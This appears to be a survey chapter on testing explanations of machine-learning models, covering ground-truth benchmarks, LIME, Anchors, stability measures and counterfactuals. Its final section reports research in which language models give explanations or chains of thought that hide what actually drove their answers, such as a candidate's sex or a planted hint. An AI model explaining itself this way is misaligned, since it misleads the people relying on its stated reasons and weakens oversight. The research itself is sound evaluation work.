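Some metrics that look like precision give much higher scores. *A Novel Approach for Benchmarking Local Binary Classification XAI Methods*, by Moustafa, describes one score as the percentage of named features that are right, but the formula is one minus the false positive rate, which divides the number of wrong names by the number of unused features. The explanation above has two wrong names and 16 unused features, so it would score 0.875, although its precision is 0.60. In a table with 48 features, like the ones Moustafa generates, the same five names would score 0.95 with the same precision.

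### Making sure that the model uses the planted features

These counts are only as good as the list of features that the model supposedly uses. One way to be certain of the list is to write the model by hand. *ShapBPT* (2026) tests its method of explaining images on a formula whose score is the proportion of an object's pixels that are visible:

$$\nu(S) = \frac{|S \cap G|}{|G|}$$

Here $S$ is the set of visible pixels and $G$ is the set of pixels that belong to the object. Only the object's pixels matter, and they all matter equally. The drawback is that such a simple formula is unusually easy to explain. It also has no layers, so it can't be used to test methods that depend on a neural network's internal values.

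The usual alternative is to generate data by a known rule and train a model on it. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, generated records with 20 features, of which only five or six determined the label, and trained a neural network on them. Katakam then compared a new attribution method, AGOP-IxG, with established ones, including LIME, which fits a weighted sum to the model's behaviour near one input. These are the precisions when each method names as many features as the rule uses:

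| Method | Rule is a weighted sum | Rule multiplies features |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.915 | 0.367 |
| AGOP-IxG | 0.895 | 0.521 |
| SHAP | 0.801 | 0.478 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.685 | 0.463 |
| Chance | 0.25 | 0.30 |

LIME did best when the rule had the same form as LIME's own approximation, and little better than chance otherwise. The second column may understate every method's performance. One of the class scores in that column is $x_0x_1 + x_2$, which involves three features, but the metric compares the top six. If the true ranking refers only to the predicted class, as it does for the weighted sum, half of those six places go to features with no importance, which an explanation can match only by luck. This affects every method, so LIME probably still ranks last.

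A more general problem with this design is that the answer key describes the rule behind the data, which the network may not have learned. On the multiplication task, Katakam's network was right about all of its training records but only 84% of new ones. It had evidently memorised some of the randomness in the training labels. If it used the irrelevant features to do so, an explanation that includes them is correct, but the benchmark counts it as wrong.

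*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) dealt with this problem by relabelling photographs of two similar bird species by coin toss, so that nothing in the original photographs predicted the label. The researchers then altered every image with a positive label, for example by adding a watermark. A network that ignores the alteration will get only 50% right on average, so one that gets 95% right must be using it. Earlier experiments lacked this guarantee. Zhou and colleagues checked a dataset in which dogs and birds always appeared on different backgrounds, and found that a network could classify the images accurately from the animals alone, the backgrounds alone, or both.

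The researchers trained 100 networks with five kinds of alteration, and 70% of the networks exceeded 95% accuracy. For networks that accurate, almost all of the attribution should fall inside the altered region. SHAP came closest of the five methods tested, but on average it put only 69% of the attribution in that region, which covered 40% of the image. The methods often highlighted a watermark when it was present but did worse when it was absent. A network may classify a photograph as negative because the corner where the watermark would be is empty, and a good explanation should then highlight that corner.

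Zhou and colleagues found a starker result in a similar experiment with beer reviews. They again assigned labels at random, then changed every article to "the" in the positive reviews and to "a" in the negative ones. The trained model was over 97% accurate, so it must have relied on the articles. Some people treat a model's attention weights, which set how much each word contributes to its summary of the text, as an explanation. But the articles received 8.6% of the total attention, only slightly more than their 7.9% share of the words. Models that first select some words as a rationale and then classify from those words alone had nearly perfect precision and recall in most settings. But when only the articles in one half of each review carried information, the rationales sometimes included useless articles from the other half.

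In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020), Arras, Osman and Samek used computer-generated scenes of three to ten geometric objects. A question such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" concerns one object, so that object's pixels are the ground truth for the explanation. Their network answered 98.2% of the 39,761 simple questions correctly. Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), which passes the network's output score backwards and divides it among the neurons that contributed, put 85% of its attribution on the right object. Integrated Gradients put 71% there, plain gradients 49%, and Grad-CAM, which produces a coarse map from one of the network's later layers, 9%.

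These are best-case figures, because Arras and colleagues chose the best version of each method using the same questions they scored it on. With a black image as the reference input, Integrated Gradients fell from 71% to 27%. The answer key is also less certain than in the coin-toss experiment. The network might examine other objects to work out which one is the tiny cyan sphere, and the key leaves out shadows, which reveal something about shape. Arras and colleagues checked this with questions about colour, which the network can answer only by examining the object, and LRP's share barely changed, at 87%.

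Researchers can also get the known answer by measuring it on the trained model. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) use artificial pictures of birds with six parts, such as a beak and a tail. They remove one part and take the change in the model's score as that part's true importance. The model was trained on birds with missing parts, so the altered pictures are not out of distribution. However, this is still a removal test that removes one part at a time, so if two parts carried the same information, each would get a true importance near zero, like the two copies of the late payment.

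The definition of the known answer can determine which method scores best. For tabular data, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues get the known answer by lowering one feature at a time by a hundredth of its range and recording the change in the output. Plain gradients scored 0.98 out of 1 against this answer, while the other five methods scored between 0.56 and 0.78. But a gradient is the rate of change for a tiny step, so the method and the known answer measure nearly the same thing. On the pictures, the ranking depended on the metric. Of the six methods tested, LIME was worst at matching the amounts of importance but best at separating important pixels from unimportant ones.

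With language models, a researcher can state the rule outright. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) gives language models rules to follow in 86 test cases, and checks whether they follow them before scoring any explanation. Four models with at least 4 billion parameters followed the rules in 88% to 97% of cases, so without the check, some explanations would have lost points for omitting a rule that the model had not followed.

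### Scrambling the weights

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed a check that doesn't need a known answer. The tester replaces a network's trained weights with random numbers, explains the same input again, and measures how similar the two explanations are. In another version, the tester retrains the network on shuffled labels. If a lender randomized the weights of its credit model and the refusal letter still listed a short credit history and recent inquiries as the reasons, those reasons could not have come from what the model had learned.

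Passing the check means much less. A program that used the model's weights to seed a random number generator and printed the results as attributions would pass easily, because its explanation would be different after every change to the model.

Guided Backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed the check, while plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Arras and colleagues found the opposite order on their scenes, where the two methods that had failed each put 58% of their attribution on the right object, well ahead of the two that had passed. They argue that a test on a scrambled network is too far removed from the real prediction to rank methods. They also dispute a theoretical result that LRP and Guided Backpropagation ignore a network's later layers. They saw no sign of this in their 12-layer network, but accept that it may matter in much deeper ones.

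These findings may be compatible. Guided Backpropagation put 72% of its attribution on objects of any kind and 58% on the object in question, so it was not just outlining everything in the scene. But an explanation could highlight the right object based on the early layers and still not reflect what the later layers did with it. Arras and colleagues' result is a good reason not to rank methods by the scrambling check, but it doesn't justify trusting an explanation that stays the same when the model's weights are random.

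### When people write the answer key

In many benchmarks, people mark the answer key. Suppose a reader marks 4 words of a film review as the evidence for its rating, and an explanation picks 5 words, 3 of which match. The F1 score is again 0.67, but it now compares the explanation with the reader's choices rather than with the model. ERASER, the collection of text datasets for which DeYoung and colleagues devised comprehensiveness and sufficiency, calls this measure *token F1*. The *pointing game* is a similar test for images. It counts a hit when the pixel with the highest attribution lies inside the object the model named.

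Both measure plausibility unless separate evidence shows that the model uses the same features people do. *AttributionLab* (2023) notes that a map highlighting the object looks right even when the network relies on something else. Image classifiers do rely on an object's surroundings, and Arras and colleagues cite work in which classifiers failed to recognise a cow on a beach. Another weakness of the pointing game is that always pointing at the centre of the image scores well.

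High agreement with people therefore does not by itself show that an explanation is faithful to the model. Mersha, Yigezu and Kalita (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI Techniques for Encoder-Based Language Models*, compared words ranked by explanation methods with words ranked by human annotators, on film reviews and tweets. LIME scored 0.9685 out of 1 for agreement on one model. This is good evidence that LIME chose words that people would choose, but the model could have reached the same answers from other words. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* uses planted rules to test faithfulness and reports agreement with human-marked words separately, under plausibility.

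### A feature that cancels noise

Sometimes researchers know exactly how a model works and still disagree about which features an explanation should name. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure rises with age, so a model has to adjust for age to make good use of blood pressure.

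To put invented numbers on this, suppose that normal blood pressure is 100 plus half of the patient's age, and that the disease depends only on how far the pressure is above normal. A good model would then compute

$$\text{score} = \text{pressure} - 100 - 0.5 \times \text{age}$$

A 60-year-old with a pressure of 140 gets a score of 10, and a reference patient aged 40 with a pressure of 120 gets 0. The Shapley values are +20 for pressure and −10 for age, so age receives a third of the total absolute attribution. Yet older people in this example are no more likely to have the disease than younger people. Age is a *suppressor variable*, meaning it improves the prediction only by removing irrelevant variation from another feature.

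A suppressor can even get the larger weight. In one of Haufe and colleagues' examples, the first feature is the outcome plus some noise, and the second is pure noise that correlates with the noise in the first. If the two noises have standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$, the weights of the best linear model satisfy

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\,c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

With variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the ratio is −1.01, so the feature that contains no information about the outcome gets slightly more weight than the one that does.

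Haufe and colleagues count it as a failure when a method gives importance to such a feature. People use attributions to judge whether a model is sensible, to look for new scientific relationships and to decide what to change in the world. In each case, they assume that a feature with a non-zero attribution is statistically associated with the outcome. Shapley values, LIME, Integrated Gradients and counterfactual explanations don't guarantee this. A doctor who saw a third of the attribution on age might reject a good model or conclude that age affects the disease. Removal tests don't detect this failure, because replacing the patient's age with 40 doubles the score from 10 to 20 and makes age look important.

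Miró-Nicolau and colleagues take the opposite view, although they don't discuss suppressors by name. They distinguish the features responsible for the outcome in the data from those that influence the model's prediction. They want explanations to include the features that influence the prediction, even when the model relies on something it shouldn't. By that standard, age belongs in the explanation, and leaving it out would lower recall.

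The disagreement depends partly on what "changing the age" means. If someone edits the age in a patient's file and leaves the blood pressure alone, the score changes. Across real people of different ages, the average score stays the same, because normal blood pressure also differs with age and the two effects cancel. Haufe and colleagues accept that most attribution methods aim to find the features a model uses, and that a developer who wants to drop unused features needs that list.

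If faithfulness means accuracy about the model, then naming the suppressor is correct, and a benchmark that counts it as an error is testing whether the explanation describes the data. But Haufe and colleagues rightly warn that people can easily misread the result. They describe a hiring model that gives weight to a protected attribute, such as sex. The model may be using sex to predict job performance, or it may be removing the influence of sex from some other feature. A reviewer can't tell from the weight alone whether it reflects discrimination or an attempt to correct for it. The reviewer also needs to know how the features and the outcome are related in the data, which no test of the model alone can show.

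### From planted cases to real models

A planted watermark either determines the label or it doesn't, but real models use many features to different degrees. For the refused credit applicant, the four largest shares were 59.5%, 31.2%, 5.7% and 3.5%. A letter that names the first two features has a recall of 2/2 if only shares above 10% count, and 2/4 if shares above 3% count. Computing recall for a real refusal therefore requires choosing a threshold, which the planted cases don't require.

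A method that finds obvious planted artefacts may still miss subtle ones, and people need explanations most for artefacts they would not notice themselves. When Zhou and colleagues varied the visibility of their alterations, SHAP gave more attribution to the more visible watermarks, although the networks also relied on the faint ones.

There is little direct evidence on whether the rankings of methods transfer from generated data to real data. Katakam also compared the methods on real records of incomes and credit card defaults. These records have no answer key, so the comparison used ROAR, the test that removes features and retrains the model. All five methods scored within 0.01 of each other on each dataset. AGOP-IxG, which had led most comparisons on generated data, came last on incomes and third on defaults. ROAR grades one ranking of features for a whole dataset, not the explanation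 of each case, so these results don't refute the earlier ones. But they give a lender no reason to expect that the best method on generated data will also be the best at explaining the lender's own refusals.

A method's failures on benchmarks with a known answer are more informative than its successes. If a method can't find a feature that determines the output by itself, we have little reason to trust it on a model with dozens of correlated features. Haufe and colleagues see benchmarks mainly as a source of counterexamples, since no set of artificial cases can cover every real situation.

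To narrow the gap, Zhou and colleagues suggest that a developer first train another model that is guaranteed to use a known feature, and check that the planned explanation method finds it. A lender could take its own application records, assign approvals and refusals at random, add a particular branch code to the refused files, and train the same type of model on the result. If the explanations of those refusals don't include the branch code, the lender shouldn't rely on the method for its real letters. If they do, the method has found one strong, simple cause in realistic data, though the causes of the real model's decisions are likely to be weaker and more entangled.

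## Local approximations and distance to the decision boundary

A credit model may be too complicated to describe as a whole but still behave simply among applicants similar to the one it refused. Local surrogates, which can be rules or weighted sums, rely on this. A tester can compare a surrogate's predictions with the model's without knowing in advance which features mattered, but has to decide how similar applicants must be to count as local. Most problems with local surrogates come from that choice.

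### Fitting a weighted sum around one applicant

The best-known local surrogate is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* To explain a refusal, LIME does the following:

1. It makes up several thousand applicants by drawing random feature values. (For text and images, it removes random words or patches instead.)
2. It runs the lender's model on each of them.
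3. It gives each made-up applicant a weight that shrinks with their distance from the real one.
4. It fits a weighted sum $g$, with a limited number of features, to the model's scores.

The fit minimises the weighted squared error

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big[f(z) - g(z)\big]^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\big(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\big)$$

where $z$ runs over the made-up applicants and $D$ is a distance. The *kernel width* $\sigma$ sets the size of the neighbourhood. With $\sigma = 1$, a made-up applicant at distance 1 gets a weight of 0.37, and one at distance 2 gets 0.02. The coefficients of $g$ are the explanation.

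Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it was right on 94% of new messages. LIME's explanation of the prediction for one message listed "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. This count gave some independent confirmation of LIME's explanation.

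They also acknowledged two limits. Listing patches of a picture can't explain a model that classifies sepia-toned pictures as "retro", because the tone covers the whole picture. And if a model is highly nonlinear even close to the input, there may be no faithful weighted sum. They suggested measuring how well the surrogate fits, which is called *local fidelity*, and showing the result to the user.

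### The same line with different scores

The weighted error can serve as a measure of local fidelity, but its size depends on the scale of the model's score. Researchers therefore often use $R^2$, which compares the surrogate's error with that of a constant prediction:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,[f(z)-g(z)]^2}{\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,[f(z)-\bar f\,]^2}$$

Here $\bar f$ is the weighted average of the model's scores. A perfect fit gets 1, a surrogate that only matches the constant prediction $\bar f$ gets 0, and a worse one gets a negative number.

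An invented model scores applicants as $x^2$, where $x$ is its only feature. For an applicant at $x = 1$, if the samples are spread evenly within a distance $h$ and weighted equally, the best-fitting line has a slope of 2 for every $h$, which is the model's true rate of change at that point. The line's $R^2$ is $15/(15 + h^2)$, which falls from 0.94 at $h = 1$ to 0.38 at $h = 5$ and 0.13 at $h = 10$, even though the slope is always correct. For an applicant at $x = 0$, the best-fitting line is flat and its $R^2$ is 0 for every $h$, although zero is the correct slope there.

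Making the neighbourhood as small as possible, as this example suggests, backfires with LIME. *S-LIME* (Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues, 2022) explains a model that classifies wines. Changing $\sigma$ from 0.75 to 100 changed the order of the features, and lowering it to 0.1 made every coefficient zero. The coefficients vanish because LIME draws its samples without regard to $\sigma$ and only weights them afterwards. If the closest sample is at distance 1, then $\sigma = 0.1$ gives it a weight of $e^{-100}$, so almost all the weight is on the applicant and the surrogate has a single point to fit. S-LIME avoids this problem for smooth models by drawing the samples closer as $\sigma$ shrinks. A random forest, however, averages many decision trees, so its score changes in steps and is usually flat very close to an applicant. An extremely local explanation then consists of zeros, which is correct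 but useless.

No single width suits every input. For three inputs to one neural network, Gaudel and colleagues found that S-LIME fitted best at widths of 0.0001, 0.003 and 0.02.

They propose choosing the width with the highest $R^2$, and they have decent evidence for this. On simple models whose important features they knew, the explanations recovered the most known features at about the width where $R^2$ peaked. It doesn't follow that one can compare $R^2$ between models. These are some of their averages:

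| Model explained | Method | $R^2$ | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, reoffending data | LIME | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Logistic regression, reoffending data | S-LIME | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Decision tree, diabetes data | LIME | 0.46 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Decision tree, reoffending data | LIME | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.33 |

Recall was about half on one model, where $R^2$ was 0.42, but near-perfect on another, where $R^2$ was 0.46. A lender could reasonably use $R^2$ to tune LIME for its own model, but it would need other evidence to set a minimum acceptable value.

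### A good fit to the wrong boundary

The score can also measure the share of samples on which the surrogate and the model make the same decision. Suppose a model uses only an applicant's debt. It approves applicants who owe less than $10,000 and refuses those who owe more, except that it approves those who owe between $21,000 and $22,000, perhaps because a few good customers in the training data happened to owe that much. For an applicant who owes $20,000, the surrogate predicts that the model refuses everyone who owes more than $10,000.

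| Debts in the test | Agreement |
|---|---|
| $0 to $40,000 | 97.5% |
| $15,000 to $25,000 | 90% |
| $18,000 to $22,000 | 75% |

The surrogate puts the boundary $10,000 away, but the nearest boundary is $1,000 away. A tester who samples widely would get a score of 97.5% and probably be satisfied. In the two narrower ranges, the surrogate always predicts a refusal, so a rule that refuses everyone would score just as well without explaining anything.

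Laugel, Renard and colleagues found this kind of error in LIME in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability* (2018). They trained a random forest on points that form two interlocking crescents and used LIME to explain its predictions at three points in different places. The true boundary curves between the crescents, but LIME drew lines with similar slopes for all three points, roughly following the overall division between the classes. Its fidelity was worse close to the points than further away, the opposite of what a local method should achieve.

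To measure this, they drew a ball around each input and tested the surrogate only inside it. They scored it by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random input from one class above a random input from the other, so a surrogate that always gives the same answer gets 0.5. On credit card records, with a ball whose radius was 5% of the distance to the furthest record, LIME averaged 0.67. Narrowing the kernel raised the average only to 0.70. The standard deviation of LIME's scores was 0.21, so for some cardholders its surrogate was probably no better than guessing.

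Laugel and colleagues got 0.85 by moving the samples. Their method first searches outwards from the applicant, in growing spheres, until it finds an input that gets the other decision. It then samples around that point instead of around the applicant, which ensures that the surrogate's samples include both decisions. The method also did best on records of breast cancer, online news and tennis matches. They note that the measure has a limitation too, because a very small ball may contain no boundary.

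A surrogate fitted at the nearest boundary shows how the decision could most easily have changed. In the debt example, the applicant may be surprised to learn that owing slightly more leads to approval. The model does behave this way, which is a defect that the better-fitting surrogate does not show.

Wide sampling can also lead LIME to select the wrong features. In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) generated records with eight features. A decision tree sorted the records into six groups, and a different set of three features determined the label within each group. They trained a random forest on the records and ran LIME 100 times on one record from each group. In three of the groups, LIME mostly chose the features that separate the groups instead of those that determine the label within the group. When they reduced the spread of the samples to a tenth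 for one of these records, LIME mostly found the right features.

### Rules that hold a decision in place

A weighted sum doesn't show which inputs it applies to. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) gives the example of a review that contains "not bad". LIME shows that "not" pushed the model towards a positive prediction, so a reader might expect the same effect in a review that contains "not good", where "not" pushes the model towards a negative one.

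Their alternative is a rule, which they call an anchor, that is enough to keep the model's decision the same whatever the other features are. For a model that predicts whether a loan will go bad, one anchor was a FICO score (a common US credit score) of 649 or less. For a loan that the model expected to be repaid, the anchor was a FICO score between 649 and 699 and an amount between $5,400 and $10,000. Two numbers describe a rule $A$:

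$$\text{precision}(A) = P\big(f(z) = f(x) \mid z \text{ satisfies } A\big) \qquad \text{coverage}(A) = P\big(z \text{ satisfies } A\big)$$

Here $z$ is a random input from a distribution that the tester chooses. Suppose 200 of 1,000 sampled applicants satisfy a rule and the model refuses 192 of those 200. The rule then has precision 0.96 and coverage 0.20. Adding a condition might leave 50 applicants, all refused, which gives precision 1.00 and coverage 0.05. Anchors searches for the rule with the largest coverage among those that meet a precision threshold, usually 0.95, so it would select the shorter rule.

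The method would need more samples before accepting the rule. With 192 refusals out of 200, the true precision could easily be 0.94, and the method requires high confidence that the threshold is met. It builds a rule one condition at a time and keeps querying the model until the estimate is clear enough. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) explains that the standard software looks for the shortest rule instead of searching directly for the largest coverage, since shorter rules usually cover more.

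More precise rules may cover fewer cases, and a rule that covers very few people is close to a restatement of one applicant's file. *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (2024) compares Anchors with a new method that has no minimum precision. Anchors' precision was always above 0.95, while the new method's was mostly between 0.8 and 0.9 on the two more complex types of model. On the most complex type, LightGBM, which adds up many small decision trees, the new method's rules covered more cases than Anchors' on every dataset the new method could process.

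Precision also has to be compared with the overall refusal rate. If a lender's model refuses 96% of all applicants, a rule with no conditions has a precision of 0.96 and a coverage of 1. Ribeiro and colleagues avoided this problem in their loan example by balancing the two classes in the data.

Even a good anchor gives only conditions that are enough for the refusal, just as a single copy of the late payment could support a refusal on its own. An applicant who doesn't meet those conditions may still be refused for another reason, so they can't tell from the anchor what to change.

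### Getting the same explanation twice

LIME draws new samples on every run, so it can give an applicant two different explanations for the same refusal, and the applicant would then have good reason to distrust both. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) calls LIME unstable by design because of this resampling.

Amparore, Perotti and Bajardi (2021), in *To trust or not to trust an explanation*, include a measure of this in LEAF, their software for testing local explanations. They explain the same input many times and compare the sets of features that each pair of runs selects:

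$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If one run selects history, inquiries and balance, and another selects history, inquiries and income, they share two of four distinct features, so their similarity is 0.5. The average over all pairs of runs is called *reiteration similarity*. In tests with 50 runs per input, SHAP was perfectly stable on a dataset with 10 features, where it can evaluate every combination of features. On datasets with 15, 30 and 279 features, it had to sample the combinations, and its explanations varied too.

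Another kind of stability concerns similar people. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, search near an input for the largest change in the explanation relative to the change in the input. This is a *local Lipschitz estimate*:

$$\hat L(x) = \max_{x' \text{ near } x} \frac{\|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\|}{\|x - x'\|}$$

where $\phi(x)$ is the list of attributions. Suppose two applicants' files are 0.05 apart, and their attributions for history and inquiries are (0.60, 0.30) and (0.50, 0.40). The change in the attributions is 0.14, so the ratio is about 2.8. There is no ideal value, and the number is mainly useful for comparing methods. Since the search can miss the worst case, the true maximum may be higher than the estimate.

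In their demonstrations, LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations of a linear model, but their explanations of a small neural network changed considerably between neighbouring inputs. Some of that variation may be legitimate, because a faithful explanation has to change when the model treats two similar applicants differently, as it would with debts of $20,900 and $21,100 in the example above. But in another of their examples, a model gave two nearly identical photographs of a dog almost the same probability, 0.7308 and 0.7307, and the maps of the important pixels were still very different.

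A stable explanation can still be false. If a lender sent every refused applicant a letter that blamed a short credit history, the letters would have perfect reiteration similarity and a Lipschitz estimate of zero. A lender could also get identical LIME explanations on every run by fixing the random seed, but this would not make them more accurate. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, by Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024), lists correctness separately from consistency (the same explanation for the same input) and continuity (similar explanations for similar inputs).

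Zhang and colleagues rely too much on stability in one of their experiments. They wanted to study COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, but had no access to it, so they trained a random forest to imitate it. Over 50 runs, LIME selected features, including race and age, that hardly varied between runs and were the same for two defendants. They considered the explanations trustworthy for this reason, but this consistency doesn't show whether the explanations match the forest or whether the forest works like COMPAS.

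A less stable explanation method can be more accurate. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) tests three methods on models simple enough for researchers to read off the correct importance of each feature. LIME was the least stable of the three and the most accurate. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) suggests one reason why stability and accuracy may conflict. For a version of LIME for continuous features, it proves that the Lipschitz constant of the explanations is at most the model's steepest slope divided by $2\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the spread of the samples. A lender can therefore make its explanations steadier by sampling more widely, but it then risks missing the nearest boundary.

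### How far away the other decision was

The distance to the decision boundary is the size of the smallest change to the input that reverses the decision. For a linear model that compares $w \cdot x + b$ with zero, it has an exact formula:

$$\text{distance} = \frac{|w \cdot x + b|}{\|w\|}$$

Here $\|w\|$ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Suppose a lender computes $3u + 4d - 5$ and refuses anyone who scores above zero, where $u$ is card use in tens of percentage points and $d$ is debt in tens of thousands of dollars. An applicant who uses 20% of their card limit and owes $10,000 is at (2, 1) and scores 5. Their distance from the boundary is $5/\sqrt{3^2+4^2} = 1.00$. The nearest point on the boundary is (1.4, 0.2), or 14% card use and $2,000 of debt.

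If the lender instead records debt in thousands of dollars, the same model becomes $3u + 0.4d - 5$ and the applicant is at (2, 10), still with a score of 5. The distance is now $5/\sqrt{9.16} = 1.65$, and the nearest point is about (0.36, 9.78). To reach it, the applicant would have to cut their card use from 20% to under 4% but pay off only about $220. The result changes only because the formula treats one unit of each feature as an equally large change, and one unit of debt is now only $1,000.

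The usual remedy is to divide each feature by how much it varies among applicants. The distance then no longer depends on the units, but it does depend on who else applied. If card use typically varies by 1 and debt by 0.25 in the original units, the distance is 1.58. If debt instead varies by 2, the distance is 0.59. Local Lipschitz estimates divide by a distance between inputs, so a change of units can alter them too.

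Most models have no such formula, so testers search for the nearest input that gets the other decision. Laugel and colleagues, for example, use growing spheres. If the search finds such an input, the boundary is no further away than that input, but the search may have missed a closer one.

The distance measures how close the case was to the boundary under the chosen scale, but it doesn't explain the refusal. Another applicant with no card use and a debt of $25,000 also scores 5 and is also 1.00 from the boundary, but debt accounts for the entire difference between their score and that of a debt-free person with no card use. Moving to the nearest boundary point requires the same change for both applicants, a reduction of 0.6 in $u$ and 0.8 in $d$, which would give the second applicant negative card use.

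The distance also does not show whether the decision was right. If the second applicant owed only $10,000 and the rest of the recorded debt belonged to someone with a similar name, the applicant's correct score would be −1 and the lender should have approved them. A tester using the uncorrected file would still report a distance of 1.00. A long distance is therefore not evidence that the file is correct, though a short one may be a reason to check it carefully.

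### Judging a suggested change

The nearest point on the boundary is also a counterfactual explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed such explanations for automated decisions in 2018, to give people useful advice without revealing how the model works, as Fresz and colleagues recount. The basic method looks for an input $x'$ that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}\big(f(x'),\, y_{\text{target}}\big) + \lambda\, d(x, x')$$

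where the first term penalises a wrong decision, the second penalises distance from the applicant, and $\lambda$ balances the two. The distance that Wachter and colleagues favoured adds up the changes to each feature after dividing them by a measure of how much that feature varies.

Conti and colleagues note that this formula doesn't penalise unrealistic combinations of features. Later methods add further terms, and researchers have developed metrics to match:

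| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Validity | Share of the suggestions for which the model really gives the other decision |
| Proximity | Distance between the suggestion and the original input |
| Sparsity | Number of features changed |
| Realism | How closely the suggestion resembles real data |
| Diversity | How different several suggestions for one person are from each other |
| Actionability | Whether the person can make the changes |
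| Robustness | Share of the suggestions that still work after the lender retrains the model |

Many papers call realism "plausibility", which is confusing because the same word describes how convincing an explanation looks.

These goals compete even in the two-feature model. Here are four suggestions for the applicant at (2, 1), in the original units:

| Suggestion | New values | Straight-line distance | Sum of changes | Features changed |
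|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest point | (1.4, 0.2) | 1.00 | 1.40 | 2 |
| Pay off all debt, use cards slightly less | (1.67, 0) | 1.05 | 1.33 | 2 |
| Reduce debt only | (2, −0.25) | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1 |
| Reduce card use only | (0.33, 1) | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1 |

The first suggestion is the closest by straight-line distance. The third is the closest by the sum of changes and changes only one feature, but it requires a negative debt. The fourth also changes only one feature and is possible, but it is the furthest away on both measures. It may still be the easiest for someone who can't find $8,000, since these distances don't measure effort.

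Offering a meaningful choice also means including suggestions farther from the applicant. The first two suggestions are on average 1.03 from the applicant and only 0.33 from each other, so they are nearly the same advice. Offering the first and fourth instead raises the distance between them to 1.33, but it also raises their average distance from the applicant to 1.33.

All four suggestions lie on the boundary, so a slight change to the model could make them fail. Suppose the lender retrains and the −5 becomes −4.8. Someone who followed any of the four would score 0.2 and be refused again. If the lender had aimed for a score of −0.5 under the old model, the nearest suggestion would have been (1.34, 0.12), which would still lead to approval after the retraining. This robustness requires a change of 1.10, which is 0.10 more than reaching the boundary does.

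The search itself may be random. When Conti and colleagues repeated their counterfactual-based ranking of features 100 times for one record, the importance scores varied noticeably. They attribute this variation to how the counterfactuals are generated.

A surrogate can also supply counterfactuals, and LEAF tests how well this works. It finds the point on the surrogate's boundary closest to the applicant and runs the real model on it. The resulting score, *prescriptivity*, is 1 if the point also lies on the real model's boundary and falls towards 0 as the model's output moves away from its value at the boundary.

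In one example, a random forest predicted from personality traits whether someone is a frequent user of caffeine. LIME's surrogate agreed with the model's decisions much better than one built from SHAP values (F1 scores of 0.762 and 0.375), but the SHAP surrogate had higher prescriptivity. Amparore and colleagues point out that local fidelity favours LIME because LIME is designed to fit the local neighbourhood. They also compared six types of model on the same data. Both methods led reliably to the decision boundary of the linear and logistic models, but neither did so for the neural network, however many features the explanation included.

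Even a suggested change that lowers a model's risk prediction may not improve a person's health. Amparore and colleagues describe a fictional 49-year-old woman who smokes and whom a model puts at high risk of heart disease, with an output of 0.81. Three changes to her record based on SHAP's explanation, including a drop in systolic blood pressure from 235 to 125.5, reduce the output to 0.49, just below the threshold. The researchers warn against concluding that these changes would make her healthier, since they are only known to change the prediction.

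## Testing the explanations that language models write

The reasoning a language model writes before answering is its *chain of thought*, and developers train "reasoning models" to write long chains of thought. An explanation the model writes after answering is a *post-hoc explanation*.

A language model writes both post-hoc explanations and chains of thought one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing each token by passing the preceding text through all its layers. The resulting sentences are not a record of what happened in those layers, and may not describe it. A post-hoc explanation comes after the answer, so it can't have contributed to it. A chain of thought can contribute, because the model computes its answer from the question and the reasoning together. But something in the question can still affect the answer directly, or affect which reasons the model writes down.

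In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 to choose between two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. It chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the candidates' sexes and changed nothing else, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited the candidates' skills, traits and ages, but never their gender. One counted the 54-year-old woman's age in her favour. Someone who read any single explanation would have had no reason to object to it.

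### Planting a hint

The best-known test of written explanations adds an influence to the prompt and checks whether the explanation mentions it. Turpin and colleagues introduced the test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they added features that favoured a particular answer, such as a suggestion from a supposed expert, and these changed the models' answers without appearing in the chains of thought. An online essay, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, explains that if the question affected the answer only through the written reasoning, cases with much the same reasoning should get the same answer. They didn't, so the question must also have affected the answer in some other way.

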